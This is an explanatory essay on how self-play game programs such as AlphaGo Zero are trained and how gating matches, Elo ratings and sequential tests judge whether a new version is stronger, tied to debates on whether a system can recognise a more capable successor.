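# Self-play gating matches and recognising stronger game-playing programs by their results

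## How a program learns a board game by playing itself

In self-play training, a game-playing program learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. This method has produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. Training produces a series of versions, and the people running it need a way to pick the strongest. They usually play two versions against each other and count the wins, which works even if nobody understands why the winner's moves are good. How well the count measures strength depends on how the games and the training work.

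### The games

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two players' results always add up to zero. Perfect information means both players can see everything relevant to the game. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) contrasts this with poker, where players hide their cards.

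In chess, each side moves different kinds of pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to trap the opponent's king. Go has simpler rules and a larger board. The players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays put unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. Whoever holds more territory at the end wins. White gets some points for moving second (7.5 in DeepMind's test matches), and the half point rules out draws.

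If both sides play perfectly from a given position in such a game, never giving away the result the position allows, the result is always the same. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, call the function that assigns this result to each position the optimal value function. In principle, a computer could work it out by following every line of play to its end. With b legal moves in a typical position and games d moves long, there are roughly b to the power d lines. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves; Go has about 250 and lasts about 150. The number of lines has 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go, so no computer will get through them all for either game.

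Programs therefore stop looking ahead at some point and estimate who is winning, and they consider only moves that seem promising. Both shortcuts need judgement, which a program can acquire by playing itself.

### The AlphaGo programs

Much of the evidence about self-play comes from one family of programs, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built between 2015 and 2018. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the first version beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Researchers call these versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around New Year 2017 and beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, that May. All three began by learning to predict the moves of human players. AlphaGo Zero, published in October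 2017, began from random play and used no human games. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

### The network

AlphaGo Zero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, written θ. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write it as

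(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, which consists of the stones on the board now, the stones at the seven preceding steps, and whose turn it is. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities that the network makes each move, one for each intersection and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Silver and colleagues describe v as a chance of winning, which is right after a change of scale, where a v of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance and a v of 0.4 to a 70% chance. Chess and shogi also have draws, so *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines AlphaZero's v as the expected result, with a draw as 0.

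The two outputs are usually called the policy (p) and the value (v). AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee used a separate network for each, while AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both. At the start of training θ is random, so both outputs are useless.

### The search

The program could simply play the move with the highest p. It plays much better if it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations of the game, guided by the network's estimates, and prefers the moves it has examined most. The search builds a tree of continuations by repeating a short routine:

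1. **Select.** Start from the position on the board and follow moves down the tree. At each position take the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average of the values found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** The path soon reaches a position that is new to the search. The network computes p and v for it, once.
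3. **Back up.** Return along the path. Add one to the visit count N of each move on it, and work the new v into each Q, counting it from the side of the player who made that move.

The bonus is U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to that move, the total covers all moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. With c = 1 and 100 total visits so far, suppose move A has P = 0.6, 79 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its average plus bonus is 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175. Move B has P = 0.3, 19 visits and an average of 0.05, which gives 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The search therefore visits B next, although A has the higher average. If B's continuations turn out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. If they keep turning out well, the search visits B more often and may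 eventually choose it, even though the network gave it half the probability of A.

During training, AlphaGo Zero makes 1,600 passes for each move, in about 0.4 seconds. It then turns the visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π, in which the most visited moves have the highest probabilities. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because, as Plaat points out, a high average may come from only a few tries, while a move gets many visits only if its average stays high.

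The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search is left over from older programs, which judged a new position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Fan still combined such games, called rollouts, with its value network's estimates. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts and relies on v instead, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program.

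Silver and colleagues entered the finished network in a tournament both with and without the search. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The network was rated 3,055 without search, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, and 5,185 with it. These ratings are for a fully trained network given five seconds a move, so the gap may have been smaller earlier in training. But the training method depends on the network playing better with search than without it.

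### The training loop

If the search reliably finds better moves than the network alone, the network can learn from the search. Once the network can produce, without searching, roughly what the search needed 1,600 passes to find, a new search can start from those better estimates and find even better moves.

The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move at random in proportion to the search's visit counts. Throughout the game, it also adds some noise to the network's probabilities. These steps are meant to make the games differ and ensure that no legal move goes untried. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and gives each position a result z, which is +1 if the eventual winner was to move and −1 otherwise. For each position, it records the position s, the search's move probabilities π, and the result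 z.

Training then adjusts θ so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. It does so by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π log p + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual result. If the network put v at 0.6 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.16. If the player lost, it is 2.56.
- **−π log p** compares the two lists of move probabilities. For each move, multiply the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's, add up the products and reverse the sign. The sum is smallest when the lists agree. A move to which the search gave 0.6 and the network only 0.1 contributes 1.38; once the network also gives it 0.6, the contribution falls to 0.31.
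- **c‖θ‖²** is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in θ, times a small constant c (0.0001 here, and unrelated to the c in the search). It discourages extreme settings that would fit the quirks of particular games.

The program reduces the loss by gradient descent. It works out which direction to move each number in θ to lower l, moves each one a little that way, and repeats. AlphaGo Zero did this on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games.

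The first full run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours the program chased captures much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

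### Where the correction comes from

Of the two training targets, π comes from the program's own search and z comes from the rules of the game. The search relies on v, so if the network misjudges some kind of position, the search will tend to misjudge it too, and training the network to copy π cannot correct the error. In contrast, z is an external ground truth that does not depend on the judgement of the agents being compared. The program starts with the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, but with no guidance on what makes a good move. It learns that from which games end in wins, both in self-play and when a search reaches a finished position.

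The scoring rules have to be exact enough for a machine to apply. Human scoring of Go assumes that the players have settled their boundaries before they stop, which a beginner program often fails to do, so DeepMind used a stricter version, the Tromp–Taylor rules, in training. To save time, the program resigned games it estimated were clearly lost, and in those games z depended on that estimate rather than the rules. To check the resignations, DeepMind played a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won.

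### Champion and candidate

More training does not guarantee a stronger player. The self-play loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. With a neural network, both steps are inexact, and an update can make the player weaker. Earlier researchers had seen self-play training cycle through the same strategies, or lose old skills while gaining new ones. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem in AlphaGo Zero, but they had built in a precaution.

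AlphaGo Zero saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network at that point, after every 1,000 training steps. The champion is the best version accepted so far, and the candidate is the newer version being tested. The champion generated all the self-play games, and a candidate replaced it only by winning a 400-game match by a large enough margin. AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), had no such match. It kept a single network, updated it continually, and always generated games with the latest version.

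A match can identify the stronger player when comparing moves with those of experts would pick the weaker one. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player needed less than a day of training to beat the one trained on human games.

During training, a system faces the same difficulty of telling whether a new version is better when that version's play is beyond it. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake, but the move went on to decide the game. The current champion is in much the same position when it judges a stronger candidate. If its own search already ranked the candidate's best moves first, it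 would be playing them. From this, sceptics conclude that a system cannot recognise a successor better than itself.

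## Whether a weaker judge can recognise a stronger player

The sceptics are mostly arguing about recursive self-improvement, in which software makes a better version of itself, which then makes a better one, and so on. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes two ways a system might do this. It could search every possible program up to some length and keep one it can prove is better, which would work in theory but take far too long. Or it could design and test its own replacement, as an engineer would. For Yampolskiy, the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one.

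### The sceptical argument

The doubt about testing comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. To improve itself deliberately, a system must choose a successor more capable than itself.
2. To choose one, it must test candidates for ability above its own level.
3. No system can test for ability above its own level.
4. Therefore no system can deliberately improve itself, and any progress it makes comes from luck or outside help.

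The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two are hard to deny. Premise 3 is doubtful, and sceptics hold mild and strong versions of it.

The mild version is that nobody yet knows how to do such testing. Yampolskiy writes that a system aiming at greater intelligence would have to "test intelligence at levels above its own", which he calls an unsolved problem. He adds that the science of testing for intelligence beyond the natural human range is at a very early stage. This is a reason for doubt, but the problem may still be solvable.

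In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list on superhuman AI, Mahoney (2008) argued without proof that an agent able to reliably "produce or test" a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent itself. If this were true, a weaker judge could not, even in principle, reliably recognise a stronger player.

Yampolskiy gives a short argument that a program cannot rewrite itself into one that solves a problem it could not solve before. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem X, but rewrites its own code into a new version that does. R did the rewriting, so the rewriting counts as part of R's solution. R could therefore solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption.

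The problem with the proof is the word "cannot". AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee in three days. If the untrained program counts as already able to beat AlphaGo Lee, because its training procedure contained everything it needed, then every program is already as capable as anything it will turn itself into. In that case, the proof no longer rules out any improvement that people care about.

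Both writers also list the claim that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, that is, one with a longer shortest possible description. Peter de Blanc answered on the list with a counterexample, a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy's memory. Its descendants are infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the original or simpler, so some machine in the line must output one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Re*, a reply in the same thread, accepted the counterexample but thought it beside the point. A theorem does limit the complexity of a program's output, but this kind of complexity does not measure ability. A billion PCs are probably not vastly more complex than one PC, but they can do far more.

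### Mahoney's duel

Mahoney wanted a model, even a toy one, in which agents improve themselves without outside help. This ruled out evolution by random change and selection unless the agent itself chose the test for selection. The parent alone had to decide which of its children were fit to survive.

Mahoney (2008), in *Re*, suggested tests that are hard to pass but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. A mathematical proof can take years to find, but a machine can check it line by line if it is written formally. Mahoney gave winning at chess as another example. An agent would make a randomly altered copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would die. He wrote that after many rounds the survivor should play chess very well.

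This was nine years before AlphaGo Zero, and it is close to a match between a champion and a candidate. Mahoney did not think it solved the problem, for several reasons:

- The copy might cheat. Since the changes are random, it might not accept the rules, and might kill its opponent after losing its queen.
- The agents might eventually solve chess, for instance by proving that it is a draw with best play. After that they could improve no further.
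- Switching to bigger and bigger factoring problems would remove the ceiling, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because many have tried and failed, so solving such a problem shows only that the solver is a little better than those who failed.
- Choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

The first two limits are real, but neither depends on the judge being weaker than the players. The other two apply to a fixed list of problems, which a match does not need. In a chess game, each player's moves set problems for the other, and these problems get harder as the players get stronger, without anyone having to know in advance how hard they are.

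Mahoney then proposed a more general duel between parent and child. The parent makes a modified copy of itself, including its memories. Each then gives the other problems whose solutions are easy to check but may or may not be hard to find, such as finding the number x for which A + x = B. The loser dies. Mahoney wrote that the winner must arguably be, on average, at least slightly more intelligent than the loser. But he noted that a modified child is on average less intelligent than its parent, and the duel may not identify the more intelligent player reliably enough to make up for that.

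A calculation with invented numbers shows when this objection holds. Suppose nine in ten children are worse than their parent and one in ten is better, always by the same amount. If the stronger of the two wins the duel with probability q, the chance that a better child takes over is 0.1 × q, and the chance that a worse one does is 0.9 × (1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.9. If q is 0.7, they are 7% and 27%, so the line of agents gets worse over time. If q is 0.95, they are 9.5% and 4.5%, so it gets better.

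Mahoney's objection shows only that a test made unreliable by noise can do more harm than good when most children are worse than their parents, not that a parent can never recognise a better child. A longer match makes the test more reliable, and a training method that produces better candidates than random changes do would lower the reliability needed.

### Judging by results

Outcome-based recognition means judging which of two agents is stronger by their results, without relying on an understanding of how they achieve them. This contradicts premise 3, because a judge can test for ability above its own level if that ability shows up in results the judge can read.

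Judging a board game by its result takes little skill. The judge of a chess match has to know which moves are legal, recognise checkmate and draws, and count the results. A computer program needs no chess strategy to do this. Mahoney's phrase "produce or test" groups two abilities, but in chess testing is much easier than producing. It took decades to produce a chess player stronger than any human, and any beginner can score its games.

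Mahoney considered other tests for superhuman intelligence, such as winning an election or making a blockbuster film, but rejected them because voters or filmgoers decide the result. He argued that such a crowd is collectively more intelligent than any individual in it, and asked how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than its own collective one. This worry makes sense when the result depends on somebody's opinion, but whether a position is checkmate does not depend on what spectators think.

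In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises a much older version of this problem when he asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks the same about a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and thinks the experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. His main example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people could not tell whether this was true when Goldman wrote, but those in Santa Fe on that day will be able to tell without any training. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the novice can conclude that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning it himself.

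Goldman also argues that an expert's repeated success is unlikely to be luck when the questions have a huge number of possible answers, as many do. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose one series of steps out of indefinitely many. Winning at Go is similar, because a player has to choose well from some 250 legal moves again and again.

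AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol fits Goldman's account well. The commentators misjudged the move, but by the end of the game anyone could see that Lee Sedol had lost.

Goldman does not claim that track records settle every dispute. A juror hearing two expert witnesses cannot look up how often each has been right. Even with the records, a novice may need some expertise to know which successes count and which were easy. A match between two programs avoids most of these problems, because both play the same game under the same conditions and every result is recorded.

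### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, considers how someone can be confident that one player is better than another while being unable to judge the moves of either. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G, and says his own chess is too weak to tell their levels apart. To predict either player's next move, he could only look for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same prediction for both in any given position.

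Yudkowsky says that his belief that Kasparov is better is a belief about how the game will end. He expects it to reach one of the many final positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and Mr. G can prove him wrong by winning. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through a city he does not know, when he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

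The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how someone facing a more intelligent agent becomes less sure what it will do and more sure how things will turn out. The term comes from the name of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The entry illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

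Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move in any position is therefore the same for both machines, yet you would still expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. These expectations would be inconsistent if you could work out everything that follows from your forecasts, but nobody can calculate that far ahead in chess.

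Your chances after a surprising move also depend on which machine played it. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances are worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays one, the lottery has probably landed on a bad move, and your chances have improved. The commentators on move 37 treated AlphaGo's surprising move as a player's error. Someone who couldn't follow the game had some reason to take the move more seriously if they knew that AlphaGo had won the first game of the match and had beaten Fan Hui 5–0.

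Strong play can be predictable in some games. Many people know the best moves in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), so nobody can surprise them by playing better. Chess and Go are far too large for anyone to know the best moves in every position.

Arbital's entry also contains an argument that resembles Mahoney's but is sound. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The argument fails if you replace "predict" with "test", because someone who has watched Deep Blue win a hundred games has very good evidence of its strength but still doesn't know what to play next.

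It helps to keep apart three things that a weaker observer might try to do:

| What the observer tries to do | What it takes | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the move | Roughly the player's own strength, if the predictions are to be right every time | The commentators did not expect it |
| Understand the move afterwards | Less, since the observer can see what followed | They at first took it for a mistake |
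| Tell who won | Knowledge of the rules | Nobody disputed that AlphaGo had won |

The strong version of premise 3 is plausible for prediction but false for telling who won. For understanding, it is partly right, and how far it holds depends on the move and the observer.

Telling who won is also the least informative of the three. A player can make a bad move and still win if the opponent fails to punish it, so one result gives little information about any single move. AlphaGo Zero's training has the same problem. It uses the final result to label even the positions that came before the winner's mistakes, and the errors average out only over a great many games.

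Vingean uncertainty also doesn't explain how to find the better of two unknown players. Yudkowsky can be confident in Kasparov because he has reason to think Kasparov is very skilled. For someone who cannot judge the moves, that reason presumably comes from earlier results. Two new programs have no earlier results, so they have to play each other before such a person can tell which is better.

### When likeness to experts misleads

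A judge who distrusts match results might instead compare each program's moves with those of strong human players. Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games, which allows a direct test of this idea. The network learned for three days from amateur games on an online Go server and was then tested on predicting moves in professional games.

The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network of the same size and 51.3% for the larger self-taught network after 40 days of training. A judge going by likeness to professionals would therefore have ranked the human-trained network first, although the smaller self-taught network had produced a stronger player within a day.

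Silver and colleagues took the lower match rate as a hint that the program was learning to play in a qualitatively different way from people. The figures fit this, but they do not rule out that some of the self-taught network's departures from professional play were bad moves. The main problem with using the match rate to measure strength is that a brilliant departure lowers it as much as a blunder does.

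The networks also had to predict who had won each professional game, and the self-taught one did better. Its average squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network; always answering "50–50" would score 0.25. (The preprint's main text gives the advantage to the human-trained network, but these are the figures in its table.) Part of the gap may be due to Silver and colleagues giving the prediction of results only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained the human-trained network. Still, the self-taught network was the stronger player, and it was better at predicting results despite being worse at predicting moves.

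Likeness to human play is some evidence of strength. A network playing at random would match professionals' moves only rarely, so a rising match rate early in training is a sign of progress. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish, each limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead. The stronger versions were generally better at predicting human moves, even those of fairly weak players. But Maia, a set of networks that the researchers trained on ordinary online players' games and used without search, predicted human moves much more accurately than either Stockfish or Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Choosing the program whose moves look most human would therefore mean choosing Maia, which the researchers designed to copy ordinary players, including their mistakes.

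AlphaGo Zero's openings show how the comparison can go wrong during a single training run. Go players study *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, much as chess players study openings. AlphaGo Zero found several of the professionals' joseki on its own. Silver and colleagues recorded which corner sequences it played most often at different times:

- After 10 hours, it preferred a weak corner move.
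- After 47 hours, its favourite was the "3-3 invasion", in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this sequence too.
- Later, it found a new variation and preferred that instead.

Plaat remarks that this progress reminds Go players of when they discovered the same joseki themselves. A teacher checking the program's play against a book of joseki would have been pleased at 47 hours and disappointed soon after, when the program dropped a sequence that professionals trust. The program was still getting stronger overall, but that does not prove that the new corner sequence was better than the old one, because the program was changing in many other ways too. To find out, one would have to play games that differed only in the corner sequence and count the wins.

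### Better at chess, worse at poker

These cases refute the claim that recognising a stronger player requires understanding its play, but they do not address another objection, which Yampolskiy calls the "multidimensionality of optimization". He argues that every change to a system makes it better at some things and worse at others. If one program is better at chess and another at poker, it is unclear which is the improvement.

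Suppose program A scores 60% against program B at chess and 40% at poker, and that chess has weight w in the overall score and poker has weight 1 − w. A's overall score is then 0.6w + 0.4(1 − w), or 0.4 + 0.2w. A scores higher overall if w is more than half, and B does if w is less. Playing more games would make the two percentages more precise but would not help determine w.

Counting results can show which language model is stronger at a particular game, but different games test different skills. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* associates chess with reasoning, Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) with social deduction, and poker with risk management. For Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 language models played 20,000 hands of poker against one another, and GPT 5.2 finished with the highest rating. That rating is evidence about poker, and someone who wants to use the model for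 something else has to decide how relevant poker is.

Yampolskiy goes too far when he writes that no change is strictly an improvement. If a new program beats the old one at both chess and poker, it is better on any weighting of the two. His objection is strongest when the goal is general intelligence, which he describes as performance over all the environments a system might meet. Nobody can test all of them, and a system ranking its possible successors would first need some way to decide which environments matter and how much, which it cannot get from counting wins. DeepMind did not face this question with AlphaGo Zero, because the program only had to play Go.

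## The gating match in AlphaGo Zero and how far its verdict can be trusted

When the only goal is to win at Go, nobody has to weigh one skill against another, but the weaker of two versions can still win a match by luck. Whoever runs the training therefore has to decide how many games to play and how large a lead to require. DeepMind set both in advance for AlphaGo Zero's gating matches, in which a candidate version played the champion.

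### How the evaluator works

Alongside self-play and training, AlphaGo Zero ran a third process, the evaluator, which decided which network should generate the games. Silver and colleagues give its routine:

1. After every 1,000 training steps, the program saves a checkpoint, which becomes the candidate.
2. The candidate plays 400 games against the champion. Both run 1,600 simulations (passes through the search tree) before each move, so the match compares the networks as they play with search.
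3. Both sides always play the move with the most visits. The match leaves out the random choice of early moves used in self-play, because DeepMind wanted the strongest play each network could produce.
4. If the candidate wins more than 55% of the games, it becomes the champion. DeepMind set the bar above one half "to avoid selecting on noise alone".
5. The champion generates the self-play games, 25,000 in each iteration, and is the opponent for the candidates that follow.

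The gate controls only which network produces the training games. When a candidate fails, training continues from the latest network rather than returning to the champion, so whatever the rejected candidate has learned passes to the next one.

### What a pass and a failure mean

More than 55% of 400 games means at least 221 wins. Suppose the candidate is exactly as strong as the champion, so that each game is a coin toss. Its wins will average 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. It needs about two standard deviations of luck to reach 221, and the chance of that is 2.0%. The same calculation gives the chance of passing for other candidates. (These percentages come from the binomial distribution, not from DeepMind.)

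| Candidate's true win rate against the champion | Chance of winning at least 221 of 400 games |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.002% |
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

A clearly weaker candidate almost never passes, so a pass is good evidence that the new champion is no worse than the old one. A failure is much weaker evidence that the candidate is no better. A candidate that would win 52% of games in the long run fails about nine times in ten, and about one time in five it wins fewer than half of the 400 games. Even a candidate that would win 55% in the long run fails slightly more often than it passes, because it must win more than 55% of the match games to pass.

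The calculation assumes that the games are independent. Because both sides always choose their most-visited move, two networks might keep playing the same openings. The search adds some randomness by rotating or reflecting each position at random before the network evaluates it. But if many games still followed similar lines, 400 of them would provide less information than 400 independent games, and luck would affect the result more than the table indicates.

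The high threshold reduces the risk Mahoney worried about, that a noisy duel might accept too many worse copies. Suppose again that nine in ten candidates are worse than the champion, with a true win rate of 45%, and one in ten is better, with 55%. Out of 100,000 candidates, the gate would accept about 4,800 of the 10,000 better ones and about 2 of the 90,000 worse ones. It would reject about half of the better candidates, but successive champions would still get stronger.

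A passing score usually exaggerates the improvement, because candidates pass partly through luck that doesn't carry over to the next match. Suppose half of all candidates are equal to the champion and the other half would beat it 52% of the time. About 84% of those that pass will be real improvements, but all of them will have scored above 55% even though none has more than a 52% chance of winning a game against the champion.

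People following Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained on their own computers, noticed both effects. The project used 400-game matches and a 55% threshold. In the 2018 forum thread *LZ's progression*, ez4u wrote that the 55% did not reliably measure the difference in strength and only showed that the new network was probably stronger. Another poster, moha, guessed that most networks that passed had a true win rate of about 52%.

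### Adding up a whole run

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 700,000 training steps and produced about 700 checkpoints. If every candidate had only equalled the champion, about 14 would still have passed by luck (700 × 2.0%), and the chance of none passing would have been less than one in a million. A string of new champions therefore does not by itself prove progress, although AlphaGo Zero clearly did improve.

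It also affects ratings. A score of 221 out of 400 corresponds to a lead of about 37 Elo points. Someone who rated each champion only from the match that promoted it would credit the imaginary run above with more than 500 points, all due to luck. In ez4u's thread, moha described a program whose rating graph would still climb even though a bug made it play random moves whichever network it loaded. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) warn that ratings estimated only from gating matches are biased upwards. They trained their own program on a 9-by-9 board to predict the margin of victory instead of the winner, and rated it by playing separate matches against networks from another project.

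Their run also shows that, although one failed match is weak evidence about a candidate, 40 in a row are good evidence that training has stalled. They copied the 400-game match, with promotion at 55% or more, and decided beforehand to stop training after 40 cycles without a promotion. They reached that point after 1.4 million self-play games. If every candidate in those cycles had a true win rate of 52% against the champion, the chance of 40 failures in a row would have been only about 0.5%. If the candidates had merely equalled the champion, the chance would have been about 36%.

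At 400 games each, 700 gating matches come to 280,000 games, only about 6% of the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played against itself in the same run. Detecting small gains reliably would have taken far more games. A match of fixed length needs about 6,800 games to pass 95% of players that truly win 52% of games against the current best player, while passing only 5% of those that are equal to it. For 700 checkpoints that is 4.7 million games, nearly as many as the self-play.

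### Why the two mistakes differ in cost

Promoting a candidate that is only equal to the champion does almost no harm, because the training games will be about as good as before and the next candidate will face an equally strong opponent. The harm from rejecting a slightly better candidate depends on how fast the network is improving.

Suppose each new checkpoint adds two percentage points to the candidate's true win rate against the current champion, giving successive candidates rates of 52%, 54%, 56% and so on. On average, a candidate will pass after 2.7 checkpoints. At about 7,000 self-play games per checkpoint, the old champion generates some 12,000 more games than it would have if each improved candidate had replaced the champion immediately. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games, so the delay hardly matters.

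If training on the champion's games can only bring the network to a 52% win rate against the champion, and further progress requires games from a better player, it takes nine or ten checkpoints on average for a candidate to pass the match by luck. The program plays about 66,000 self-play games in the meantime. The same delay recurs at every step, but the steps are worth having. If the odds multiply, as Elo ratings assume, ten successive gains of this size would produce a player that wins 69% of its games against the original champion.

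Moha added that each candidate is the previous network after more training, not a random alteration, so there is reason to expect it to be slightly better before it plays any games. On this view, the match is there to catch a candidate that is much worse, and a lower threshold would be enough.

### A lower bar and a flexible length

The open-source Go program KataGo requires a candidate to win only 100 of 200 games against the current network (Wu 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). A candidate equal to the current network passes 53% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 52% passes 74% of the time, compared with 2% and 11% in AlphaGo Zero. But a 48% candidate also passes 31% of the time, and a 45% candidate 9% of the time. A 40% candidate passes only about 0.2% of the time, so the gate still almost always rejects much weaker networks.

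Wu reduced the noise in other ways. Each KataGo candidate is a weighted average of several recent checkpoints. For the gating games, he turned off the added noise and forced exploration that KataGo uses in self-play, and fixed White's compensation at 7.5 points. Some randomness in the choice of moves remained. Searches were limited to 300 positions at first and 400 later, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations. Gating took 2 of the project's peak of 28 graphics processors.

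Both gates play the same number of games however strong the candidate is. If a candidate has won 90 of its first 100 games, the other 300 are clearly unnecessary. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, West, Maire and colleagues (2019) used the results so far to decide when to stop each match. They trained a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero to play a simplified form of Racing Kings, a chess variant in which the first king to reach the far side wins. During each match they calculated a Wilson confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the candidate's true win rate. The candidate replaced the champion if the whole 95% interval lay above one half, and the champion stayed if it lay below. They also stopped the match and kept the champion once the interval was less than ten percentage points wide, which takes about 400 games between equal players.

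This rule gives an equal player many chances to seem better by luck. A 95% interval is right about 95% of the time if one checks it once, after a number of games chosen in advance. Checking after every game and stopping at the first favourable result leads to more errors. Even checking just twice, after 200 and 400 games, raises an equal player's chance of seeming better from 2.5% to about 4%. If the rule applies from the first game, a candidate that wins its first six games is accepted at once, and an equal player has a 1 in 64 chance of doing that.

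West and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not give exactly 95% confidence, but consider it precise enough for choosing which network generates training games. This is reasonable, because promoting an equally strong player does little harm. Testing changes that are harder to undo requires a rule that accounts for constant checking of the results.

### The sequential probability ratio test

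The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses about the candidate. Under H0 its true win rate is p0, for example 50%. Under H1 it is p1, for example 55%. After each game, one works out how much more probable the results so far would be under H1 than under H0. With W wins, L losses and no draws, the logarithm of that ratio is

LLR = W × log(p1 / p0) + L × log((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))

This log-likelihood ratio starts at zero. With the example values, each win adds 0.095 and each loss subtracts 0.105. The match ends when the total reaches either an upper bound, where the candidate is accepted, or a lower bound, where it is rejected.

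The bounds follow from the error rates one will tolerate. Let α be the chance of accepting the candidate if H0 is true, and β the chance of rejecting it if H1 is true. Suppose the upper bound is log A. Any series of results that ends there is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. The same ratio holds for the total over all such series, so the chance of acceptance under H1, 1 − β, is at least A times the chance under H0, α. Therefore α is at most (1 − β) / A, and setting A to (1 − β) / α keeps the error rate close to the intended one. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is log(β / (1 − α)).

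If both error rates are 5%, A is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the bounds are log 19 = 2.94 and −2.94. Ajedrecista, a regular on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, recommends these values to programmers with modest computers, and Stockfish uses them too. Because the argument covers every stopping point, testers can check the result after each game without raising the error rates.

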